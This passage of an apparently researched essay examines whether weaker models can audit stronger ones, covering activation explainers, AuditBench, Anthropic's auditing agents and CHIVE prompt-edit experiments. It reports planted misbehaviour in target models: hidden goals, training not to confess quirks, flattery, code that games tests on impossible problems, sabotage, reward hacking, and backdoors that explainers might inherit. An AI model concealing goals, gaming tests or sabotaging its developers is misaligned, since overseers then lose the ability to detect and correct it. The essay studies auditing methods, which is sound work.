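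These results suggest that an explainer's capability matters less than how similar its activations are to the target's. On a measure of this similarity, Llama 3 8B scored 97%, the Instruct version 85%, the 70B model with its pre-trained projection 21%, and Qwen about zero. Explainers with more similar activations generally wrote better descriptions.

The two 70B rows are the best evidence because the explainer was the same model in both. A better starting projection raised its score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, and a difference in capability can't explain that increase.

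Similarity also reduced the amount of labelled data needed for training. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, less than 1% of those available, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own. This difference could matter a great deal for a new frontier model, where few reliable descriptions are available for training.

But "similar" here means that the models use nearly the same coordinates, not necessarily that they have the same concepts. Qwen scored 70.3 on held-out features even though its activations barely lined up with the target's, so it presumably had many of the right concepts and learned to translate some of the features. The translation didn't work well on full activations, though.

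The 70B model may also have had an unfair disadvantage. Li and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which uses less compute than full training but limits how a model can change, and they limited the projection in the same way. A random projection might never become a good translation under that limit. The 8B model did as well with LoRA as without it, but it had no projection to learn. The limit probably isn't the whole explanation, since Qwen had full training and also struggled with full activations.

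Capability does seem to help once the coordinates are close enough. Li and colleagues repeated the held-out test with Gemma 2 9B as the target:

| Explainer | Score on Gemma 2 9B's held-out features |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 57.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B (the target itself) | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5 |
| Copying the nearest description from the same layer | 33.1 |

The Instruct version explained Gemma better than Gemma itself did, which suggests that similarity isn't all that matters. Li and colleagues think the Instruct version did better because of abilities it gained from being trained to follow instructions.

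Llama explaining Gemma is the closest their experiments come to a smaller model explaining a larger one, though the two are nearly the same size. The result can be compared with EleutherAI's, where a Llama model of the same size explained features of the same Gemma model. When Llama read text, it did most of what a far larger explainer could do, but when it read directions, it barely beat copying. The scores are on different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Llama did poorly on directions because it couldn't interpret Gemma's coordinates well, not because Gemma's concepts were too hard for it.

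An explainer much smaller than its target would also lose information in the projection. Although projecting 4,096 numbers to 8,192 doesn't have to lose anything, projecting 8,192 to 4,096 must lose at least half of the independent directions. That might be harmless if the target makes little use of the lost directions. However, the projection is pre-trained to match the explainer's own activations, so it would tend to keep what both models represent and drop the concepts that only the target has, which are the ones an investigator would most want to find.

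### Whether models have privileged access to themselves

Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model may explain itself better than other models trained on the same data can explain it. A large advantage would be a problem for any separate investigator, weak or strong.

They found the same pattern in two other tasks, with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each explaining itself and the other. In one task, the explainer predicted how the target's answer would change if researchers replaced some of its activations. In the other, the target saw a multiple-choice question with a hint, and the explainer predicted what the target would answer without the hint. The table shows how often the explainer was exactly right:

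| Target | Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

An explainer can have this advantage without reading its own internals. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen on the first task without showing it the replacement activations, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still higher than Llama's score with the activations. Qwen may have done well mainly because it would answer the original question much as the target would, since the target is another copy of Qwen.

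Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access when they trained models to judge prompt edits. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B each judged the other model as well as that model judged itself. For each model being judged, both trained on the same 23,944 claims and were tested on about 1,400 to 1,500 new ones.

The tasks differ in what the explainer has to read. Karvonen and colleagues gave it only the conversation and the proposed edit, with no activations, so it didn't need to share the target's activation space. Their result is therefore compatible with a model being much better than other models at describing its own features.

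The hint task is harder to reconcile with theirs, because it also uses only text and involves nearly the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure what explains the disagreement. Privileged access may be fragile, since an earlier study of hints with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B didn't find it either. Or their more varied prompts may require more training data, because a model might have to learn how the target generally behaves before it can benefit from any special knowledge of itself.

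The lack of a self-advantage is mildly encouraging for a weak investigator, especially since Li and colleagues found Llama to be the weaker explainer overall. But the two models are close in size, so the result is little evidence of how well a small model would predict a frontier one.

### Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders

Two newer kinds of explainer are more flexible. One, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The investigator chooses part of a conversation, software passes the target's activations from that part to the oracle, and the investigator asks a question such as "Which answer is the model about to give?"

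A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. One model turns the activation into text, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply reference descriptions.

That is an advantage because reference descriptions are often poor. Li and colleagues examined 100 cases where their explainer had received the lowest possible score. About 27% were clearly the explainer's mistakes, while poor reference descriptions accounted for about 44%. For example, the explainer correctly described one feature, which responded to phrases such as "rather than", as marking contrasts, but its reference description was of technical terms about computation.

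Researchers usually make both kinds of explainer by fine-tuning a copy of the target. The copy already has the target's concepts and represents them in the same coordinates, so it doesn't need to translate the target's activations. But each target needs its own explainer. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, used one natural-language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B and another for Qwen3-8B.

A small, unrelated explainer may be unable to read the target's activations, but an explainer made from the target is about as strong as the target, so it isn't a weak investigator.

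### Relying on an explainer made from the target

A weak agent could run the investigation and consult the strong explainer only when it needs to read an activation. This is safer than letting a copy of the target run the whole investigation, because the explainer needs no tools, internet access or memory of earlier questions. It receives the activation and returns a short text, while the weak agent decides what to examine and what to conclude.

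But the agent would then depend on the explainer for everything it learned about the activations. If the target has a backdoor, a copy of the target could have it too, and training the copy to describe activations might not remove it. Li and colleagues also warn that a model that better understands how it works might be better at deception.

A more ordinary problem is that an explainer can write a fluent description that is unintentionally wrong. A weak agent is poorly equipped to notice the error if it doesn't understand the subject. Even accurate descriptions may not be useful. Karvonen and colleagues found that neither kind of explainer improved an agent's predictions about prompt edits.

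The agent can check some descriptions without trusting the explainer. If the explainer says that a feature responds to legal deadlines, the agent can collect new passages with and without legal deadlines and measure the feature's activations on them. Li and colleagues recommend checking against more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

A description of a single activation is harder to check, because it makes no obvious prediction about other text. If a natural-language autoencoder can accurately reconstruct the activation from the description, that is some evidence that the description is informative. But both halves of the autoencoder come from the target, so they could come to rely on wording that works for reconstruction but that no one else can interpret. Choi and colleagues raise a similar concern about their trained simulator, which might reward descriptions that people find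 less interpretable.

A weaker relative of the target might be a better explainer. Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, so an explainer doesn't have to be an exact copy of the target. A developer could try an earlier version of its frontier model, saved before the training that made the model good at long tasks. That version would probably share many of the target's coordinates but be less able to plan and act.

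It is unclear how much weaker the relative could be. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are close in ability, and Gemma's Instruct version performed better, which suggests that an explainer with less training would write worse descriptions. The earlier version might also lack concepts that the target learned later. Even so, the target's internals would need much less translation for it than for a small model from an unrelated family.

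## Proposing the right hypothesis

An investigator with a good description of an activation still has to work out what it is evidence of. Suppose an explainer reports that a target's activations relate to AI regulation. The target may be biased for or against regulation, or it may just be answering a question about it. Checking any one of these hypotheses is fairly easy, but thinking of the right one, out of everything that could be wrong with a model, depends much more on the investigator's ability.

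### An auditing game with 56 targets

AuditBench, the auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues built, tests this step on a large scale. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others depend on the circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

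The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, making 56 targets. They taught it with either 3,000 sample conversations in which the model displays the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained the model not to admit to the behaviour. The milder version used only examples of answers that did not reveal it, while the harsher version also used confessions as examples of what not to write.

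The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is probably more capable than Llama 3.3 70B. It could always chat with the target, and in most versions of the experiment it had one extra tool. It kept a research log and a list of candidate behaviours, and made its ten guesses at the end. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

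Like prefilling, two other tools make the target write something other than a normal reply. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message. All three tools also had a version in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, software runs the target on all of them, and the investigator receives the results.

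| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the investigator's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
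| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

With chat alone, Haiku missed the behaviour in almost two thirds of its runs, despite having ten guesses. Haiku could easily understand a one-line description of each of the 14 behaviours, so difficulty understanding the concepts doesn't explain its failures. An investigator weaker than its target would also have to search for the right hypothesis, and might lack some of the concepts needed to form it.

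### How the target's training affected success

Averaged over all the tools, Haiku succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the harsher training.

Text completion with generated prompts did very well on the document-trained targets, at 86.6% after the milder training and 82.6% after the harsher training. A model that continues raw text tends to produce the kind of text it was trained on, and these targets were trained on documents that explicitly describe the behaviour. Haiku may therefore have had little to work out, because the targets' completions more or less stated the hypothesis.

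On the hardest targets, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse. Haiku may have had the evidence but failed to interpret it, or the tools may have turned up little evidence. A more capable investigator would help more in the first case.

### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

To separate the two, Sheshadri and colleagues also ran the tools without the agent. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 which behaviour they had planted and asked it whether each piece of output pointed to that behaviour. Some tools produced good evidence by this standard but didn't help Haiku investigate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

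One problem is that the investigator underuses good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, Haiku never tried it. Some behaviours in the document-trained targets came out reliably when a second model wrote the prompts, but Haiku found them in only about 15% of runs when it wrote the prompts itself.

Noisy tools can also lead the investigator away from ideas it would otherwise have had. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and Haiku then investigated those faults. The Petri summaries had a more mixed effect. With them, Haiku found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with plain chat, but it found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64, down from 60. In runs where it read the summaries, Haiku questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs it asked about ideas taken from Petri, such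 as self-preservation.

The remaining cause is that the investigator sees the right evidence and draws the wrong conclusion. One target writes code that just returns the answers the tests expect when it is given a programming problem that can't be solved. Its sparse autoencoder features included a strong hint, a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but Haiku responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but Haiku took it for sycophancy.

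These mistakes are the most worrying for a weak investigator, because better tools wouldn't obviously prevent them. The evidence was already in plain English.

Sparse autoencoder features did help with another target, which is sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. On the version with document training and the milder training against confessing, Haiku found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so Haiku asked the target about AI policy until a bias specific to AI appeared. Other tools worked better still. Haiku succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with text completion and prefilling with generated prompts. This target was also one of the 12 the researchers had used to tune their tools.

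The regulation features may have been more useful than the programming one because they identified a topic, and asking about that topic was enough to bring out the behaviour. An ordinary coding question wouldn't bring out the cheating, so Haiku would have had to guess that the target misbehaves on impossible problems and then write one. If this explanation is right, features help a weak investigator much more when it can get the right question directly from them than when it has to infer what triggers the behaviour.

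### Whether scaffolding can replace ability

Scaffolding is the software and instructions that organise a model's work. The tools with generated prompts are a form of scaffolding, and the second model, which wrote the prompts, was also Claude Haiku 4.5. So success rose by 16 to 22 percentage points without help from a more capable model. Haiku could write prompts that exposed the behaviour but usually didn't when left to decide for itself.

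Some of a weak investigator's failures come from stopping too early rather than from a lack of ability, and software can make it keep trying.

But the scaffolding also gave Haiku more to work with. Tool outputs didn't count towards its 25,000-token limit, so it could read the target's responses to 100 prompts after a single request. People also decided to have the target write the user's messages, and they wrote the instructions for generating prompts. For the target that flatters Anthropic researchers, this worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Haiku then only had to notice the pattern and compare how the target treated people from other companies.

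The benefit also largely disappeared on the hardest targets. Scaffolding can make an investigator look in more places, but it can't interpret an ambiguous result for the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect good scaffolding to matter less as agents become more capable, which implies it matters most for weak ones. AuditBench used Haiku as the investigator throughout, so it doesn't show how much a better or worse investigator would have changed the results.

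### Running many investigators at once

A developer could also run many copies of a weak investigator and hope that one of them proposes the right hypothesis. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with an investigator that could chat with the target, use interpretability tools and search the target's training data. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Its hidden goal was to please the reward models that score answers during training, even where users would prefer something else. Three of four human teams had found this goal in an earlier game.

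*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigator found the goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings. The announcement doesn't name the investigator's model, but the investigator was probably stronger than its target, because Anthropic was using these agents to audit Claude Opus 4 at the time.

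Pooling helped because different runs could fixate on different early hypotheses. But pooling only four runs could account for the 42% success rate. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed 43% of the time. With ten runs, that rises to 75%, so if Anthropic pooled ten or more, either the runs shared the same blind spots or the outer loop failed to recognise some of the right answers. Both problems could be worse for a weak investigator, because copies of a model that lacks an idea will all lack it, and a weak model may not recognise a good idea when one copy produces it.

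Anthropic's second agent had the easier job of designing a test for a behaviour that researchers specified. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This figure isn't directly comparable with the first agent's 13%, because the two agents worked on different targets, but the difference fits the view that testing a hypothesis is much easier than finding one. A third agent held hundreds of conversations at once and surfaced 7 of 10 planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

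The 13% and 42% figures may overstate the investigator's ability, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and test it, although it took steps to avoid overfitting. The figures may also reflect the investigator's trouble keeping track of what it had done during a long investigation, which has little to do with the quality of its ideas.

A person can supply some of the judgement that an agent lacks. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person worked with an auditing agent on five models. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Including harmless models is a useful check that AuditBench lacks. Every AuditBench target has something to find, and an investigator isn't penalised for wrong guesses or for suspecting every model.

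### Revising a hypothesis

An investigator can start with a bad hypothesis if it can improve it. InterpAgent, the system that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built to explain features, tests and revises several hypotheses. For each one, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't, then runs them all through the target model. It scores the hypothesis on seven measures, such as how well it separates the two sets of prompts. It then revises the leading hypotheses based on where they did badly. If two quite different hypotheses still do equally well at the end, it reports that the feature probably responds to more than one thing.

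For one feature in a Gemma 2 model, the first hypothesis was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in discussions of technology. The tests showed that the text was in informal French, which the hypothesis had left out. All four revisions mentioned French and ranked above the original.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried three models as the investigator and measured how often a revised hypothesis ranked above the model's own first guess:

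| Investigator | Features where a revision came top | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 83.3% | 60 |

The table is weak evidence that stronger investigators are better at revising, because each model was compared only with itself and on a different number of features. It also doesn't show which model's final hypotheses were best.

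The comparison between first guesses and revisions can also favor revisions. The system could make four rounds of revisions, so one first guess might compete with four revised ones. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come top 80% of the time. The figure would be lower if the agent stopped early or if the revisions were nearly identical. Even so, the results for Gemini and Claude are close to what luck could produce, and GPT-4o mini's revisions may often have been worse than its first guess. The French example shows that revision can work, but not that it usually does.

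### Different investigators on the same targets

The most direct way to measure how much the investigator's ability matters is to change the investigator and keep the target the same. FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, was an early step towards this. It replaced the target model with black-box functions and evaluated open-ended descriptions of what they did. Functions are convenient targets because the correct answer is known, but describing one is very different from explaining a language model's internals.

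*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* comes closer. Its 84 targets are very small networks that researchers built to perform simple tasks such as counting, sorting and matching, so the role of each component is known. The investigator receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It has to choose each component's role from five options, describe that role in its own words, and say what task the whole circuit performs. Four models took the part of the investigator:

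| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Identified the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Qwen is probably much smaller than the other three models, but it was almost as good at choosing from five roles. This is somewhat less impressive than it seems, since always picking the most common role would be right 44% of the time. When Qwen had to produce its own explanation, it fell far behind, identifying the task in a quarter of cases while the others did so in 63% to 83%.

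Qwen's code ran without errors more often than GPT-5.4's, so bad code doesn't explain the difference. But the scores don't establish exactly where Qwen went wrong. It might have proposed poor hypotheses, tested good ones badly, or failed to combine the roles into an account of the task. The stronger models mostly failed at testing, so proposing hypotheses may stop being the main obstacle once an investigator is capable enough for its target.

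All four investigators were far more capable than these targets, whose circuits have about two components on average, so Qwen's result is discouraging. The 30-billion-parameter model usually couldn't identify what a tiny network was doing, even with the circuit already located and examples of its behaviour to read. The result shows that an investigator needs a minimum ability for even a simple target, but not how fast that minimum rises as targets become more capable.

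The same researchers tried GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. Llama is a real language model, but other researchers had already published an account of this circuit, so the investigators might have reproduced it from their training data. The researchers left two tasks out of the main test for that reason. An investigator that relies on recalling published explanations will do better in tests than on a new frontier model, because nobody will have published an explanation of that model's circuits.

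Comparisons like these also need many runs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes auditors based on Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus and on Qwen3.5-plus. Each auditor received the same files from a training run and had to detect when the model in training began to exploit flaws in its scoring. In repeated trials, general-purpose auditors sometimes raised no alarm and sometimes placed the start of the exploitation much too early or too late. With that much variation, a single run of each auditor would be weak evidence of which model investigates better.

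### How realistic planted behaviours are

Auditing games need planted behaviours so that the agent's answer can be checked against a known one. But a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an agent received words and sample texts derived from the difference between a model's activations before and after training on a narrow topic. It worked out the topic much more accurately than agents that could only chat with the model. An agent that does well at finding planted behaviours may therefore be relying on traces that a natural behaviour wouldn't leave.

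Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much an investigator's success in identifying a behaviour depends on how researchers plant it. A model organism is a model trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can study it. The team made 61 from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven training methods. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The team adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. An investigator that didn't know the quirk then tried to identify it from an activation oracle's reports.

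The investigator succeeded 41.1% of the time on average with these models. When the researchers trained fresh models on the first models' ordinary outputs, the quirk was again about equally strong, but the success rate fell to 16.3%. In the most realistic of the seven methods, they worked the quirk into the data from OLMo's original training instead of adding it afterwards, and the investigator succeeded only 10.8% of the time. So two target models can behave in much the same way while one is several times harder to interpret.

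Mixing unrelated examples into the training data, which should make a quirk harder to spot, had inconsistent effects. Across eight comparisons, the investigator did substantially worse in two, substantially better in two, and about the same in four. A training method that produced hard targets for one quirk often produced easy ones for another. The tools worked best when the investigator could compare the target with a copy from before the quirk was trained in, but a new frontier model often has no such copy.

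The targets had only about a billion parameters, so these percentages may not apply to larger models. But they are a good reason not to treat AuditBench's 35.5% as the chance that Haiku would find a real problem in Llama. AuditBench didn't match the strength of each behaviour across its four kinds of target, so the hardest targets may be hard partly because they misbehave less often.

Planting a behaviour can also have side effects. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good model organism should display the behaviour, keep its general abilities, and otherwise write and compute much as it did before. Earlier work mostly measured only whether the model displayed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found a side effect when they checked 11,060 of their investigation transcripts. In about a fifth of them, the target had continued past the end of its reply and invented the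 user's next message. This came from a mistake in the data for the harsher training, so the researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected targets and repeated their experiments. An investigator that reported this habit would have been right about the target but still lost the game, because the habit was not the planted behaviour.

Planted behaviours are also limited in a way that more realistic training can't fix, because researchers can only plant behaviours they can describe. AuditBench's behaviours each fit in a sentence. A target far more capable than its investigator might do something that nobody has thought of, for reasons that are hard to state briefly. An auditing game can't include that behaviour, so a weak investigator could do well in every game and still not know what to look for in such a target.

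## Testing hypotheses by experiment

An investigator that has thought of the right hypothesis still has to confirm it. A weak investigator is most likely to succeed at this step because it can change the target's input, run the target again and count the results, instead of settling the question by reasoning. The count depends on the target's behaviour, so a far more capable investigator would get the same count from the same run.

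Karvonen and colleagues built their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), around this idea. One mistake they found with it involves the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. When Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing the function, it usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

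### From an odd answer to a tested cause

CHIVE has four steps:

1. Sample. The target answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of its 30 answers.
2. Screen. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected they are. If the rating is at least 3 and the behaviour occurs in at least 30% of the answers, the investigation goes ahead. The investigator also writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour. For Gemma, it was roughly whether the answer treats max as the top of the range.
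3. Investigate. An agent tests 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new answers after each one. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the same yes/no question to every answer.
4. Verify. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For their evaluations, the researchers kept investigations that scored at least 8.

When the agent renamed the two parameters from max and min to a and b, and changed nothing else, the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30. Its other edits narrowed down the cause:

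| Edit to the prompt | Answers that misstated the range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename only min | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs in the function | 43% |

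Gemma usually traced the arithmetic correctly and then contradicted it in its summary. The names apparently suggested a range so strongly that Gemma disregarded its own calculation, and both names were needed for this effect. An investigator that renamed only "max" would have seen most of the errors disappear and might have concluded that "max" alone caused them.

A fairly weak model could have made any of these edits. Renaming a parameter doesn't require understanding why the name matters, and counting wrong answers is easy once someone has defined what counts as wrong.

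Chance can also change the counts. Suppose an edit has no effect and the behaviour occurs in half of all answers, which is when the counts vary most. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after it, the two rates will differ by 50 percentage points or more in about one in 7,400 tests. With 10 answers each, the number Karvonen and colleagues used for their cheaper training data, this happens in about 4% of tests. A developer can therefore make the tests more reliable by collecting more answers, even with the same investigator.

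### Whether the investigator has to match the target

Karvonen and colleagues turn each investigation into claims that a particular edit changes a particular behaviour. They label a claim true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was 15 points or less.

Their argument that these labels are valid whichever model chose the edits is convincing, but it doesn't extend to the agent's explanations. The researchers don't treat those as ground truth, because they expect many of them to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. An explanation such as "Gemma is misled by names that imply a range" is an interpretation of several measurements, such as the finding that renaming the parameters removes the error, and its quality still depends on the investigator.

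Their evidence on cost is also limited. They put the cost of using Qwen3.5-397B at less than 10% of the cost of Opus, but this is an estimate, because they ran Qwen on their own servers and their appendix gives no price for the run. According to the appendix, Qwen used 180,000 input and 5,100 output tokens per investigation, compared with 261,000 and 8,200 for Opus. Most of the saving would therefore have to come from a lower price per token, which is plausible for an open model.

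Qwen was also investigating itself, so there was no capability gap. The run does support the claim about labels, however. After training on the results of its own investigations, Qwen predicted the effects of new edits, designed by Claude Opus 4.6, about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did. Qwen's labels were therefore good enough to teach it to predict the results of a stronger investigator's experiments.

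Karvonen and colleagues explain that using Opus to study the much weaker Qwen3-8B is unrealistic because a frontier model could only be investigated by a model of roughly its own capability. Their point is about how strong an investigator can be. Taken literally, the remark would also rule out weaker investigators, but it doesn't show that they would fail, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't try one.

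Later work hasn't filled this gap. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses CHIVE on Qwen3.6-27B, again with Opus 4.6 as the investigator. The claim that labels stay accurate with a weak investigator therefore rests mainly on the logic of the experiment, which is strong. It is much less certain that a weak investigator would choose edits worth labelling.

### Judging an explanation by its predictions

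Experiments can also test an explanation that the investigator didn't come up with. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well they let a reader predict what the model will do with different inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation was misleading.

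They measured this as:

precision = correct predictions ÷ all new questions where the explanation implies an answer

For yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. In one case, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is uncommon there, then said pork belly would not be hard to find.

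People's ratings of how plausible an explanation sounded had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01 to 0.02). Judging explanations by how they sound would therefore do little to help an investigator pick the accurate ones, so even a strong investigator has good reason to prefer experiments.

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning turned on. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers and described the show as a big hit in its reasoning. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30. A weak investigator could have run this test and refuted the plausible explanation that Qwen chose the show for its popularity.

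### Three tools that didn't improve predictions

If white-box tools reveal why a model does something, they should help an agent predict what a prompt edit will do. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with CHIVE's claims. A predictor agent received the conversation and a claim, such as that renaming the parameters would change the error rate by at least 30 points, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions it could also make up to five calls to one tool: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder with described features. It couldn't edit prompts or change activations, because that would be running the experiment or something close to it.

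The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
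| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Opus also gained nothing when the target was Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls or how much the tools returned made no real difference. The researchers even had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

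Their explanation is that the tools' output often mentions both what the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but doesn't connect them. In the natural-language autoencoder's output, they found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of the 479 true claims they checked. Weaker hints of a causal link were more common for true claims than for false ones (47% against 30%), but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation.

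The hints could also mislead the predictor. In one conversation about streaming, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. Without the autoencoder's descriptions, the predictor noticed where the name came from and gave a probability of 0.56 that changing the default would affect the behaviour. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. After reading them, the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen him for his fame, and lowered the probability to 0.32.

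Some of the same tools did help in auditing games such as AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the traces that planting a behaviour leaves in the model's activations. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually something in the conversation, so finding it in the activations reveals nothing new.

The result covers only three tools, all of which read activations. A method that traces circuits or studies the model's weights might do better. The highest achievable score is unknown, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit. The researchers also chose behaviours that can be explained by editing prompts, but interpretability tools matter most for questions that such experiments cannot answer. Barez and colleagues consider making these tools useful to agents an open problem.

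It is also unclear how the result applies to a weak investigator. All three predictors were far more capable than Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, and they inferred a lot from the conversation alone. A predictor weaker than its target would probably infer less, so a tool could help it more, but it would also have more trouble noticing when the tool is wrong.

Another of Karvonen and colleagues' experiments did include a real capability gap. They trained Qwen3.5-397B to explain its own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five models, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, to help them predict the effects of prompt edits. The explanations improved the weakest models' predictions but worsened those of the strongest, because they were specific and confident but often wrong. So a weak investigator may benefit from a flawed explanation that a strong one would do better to ignore, though either would do better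 still to run the edit.

### Making up for weak guesses with more guesses

When tests are cheap, an investigator can afford to be wrong most of the time. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each guess has a 5% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the investigator tests 45 of them:

chance that at least one guess is right = 1 − 0.95<sup>45</sup> ≈ 90%

But if each test also has a 1% chance of making a wrong guess look right, errors accumulate too:

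chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.99<sup>45</sup> ≈ 36%

The investigator will probably find a right answer, but it may also accept a wrong one. It can guard against this by repeating any test that comes out positive. If errors come only from random variation, a wrong guess with a 1% chance of passing once has a 0.01% chance of passing twice, and the chance of any false positive in 45 tests falls to about 0.4%. Repetition doesn't help if the error comes from a badly designed edit, because the same edit will produce the same error again.

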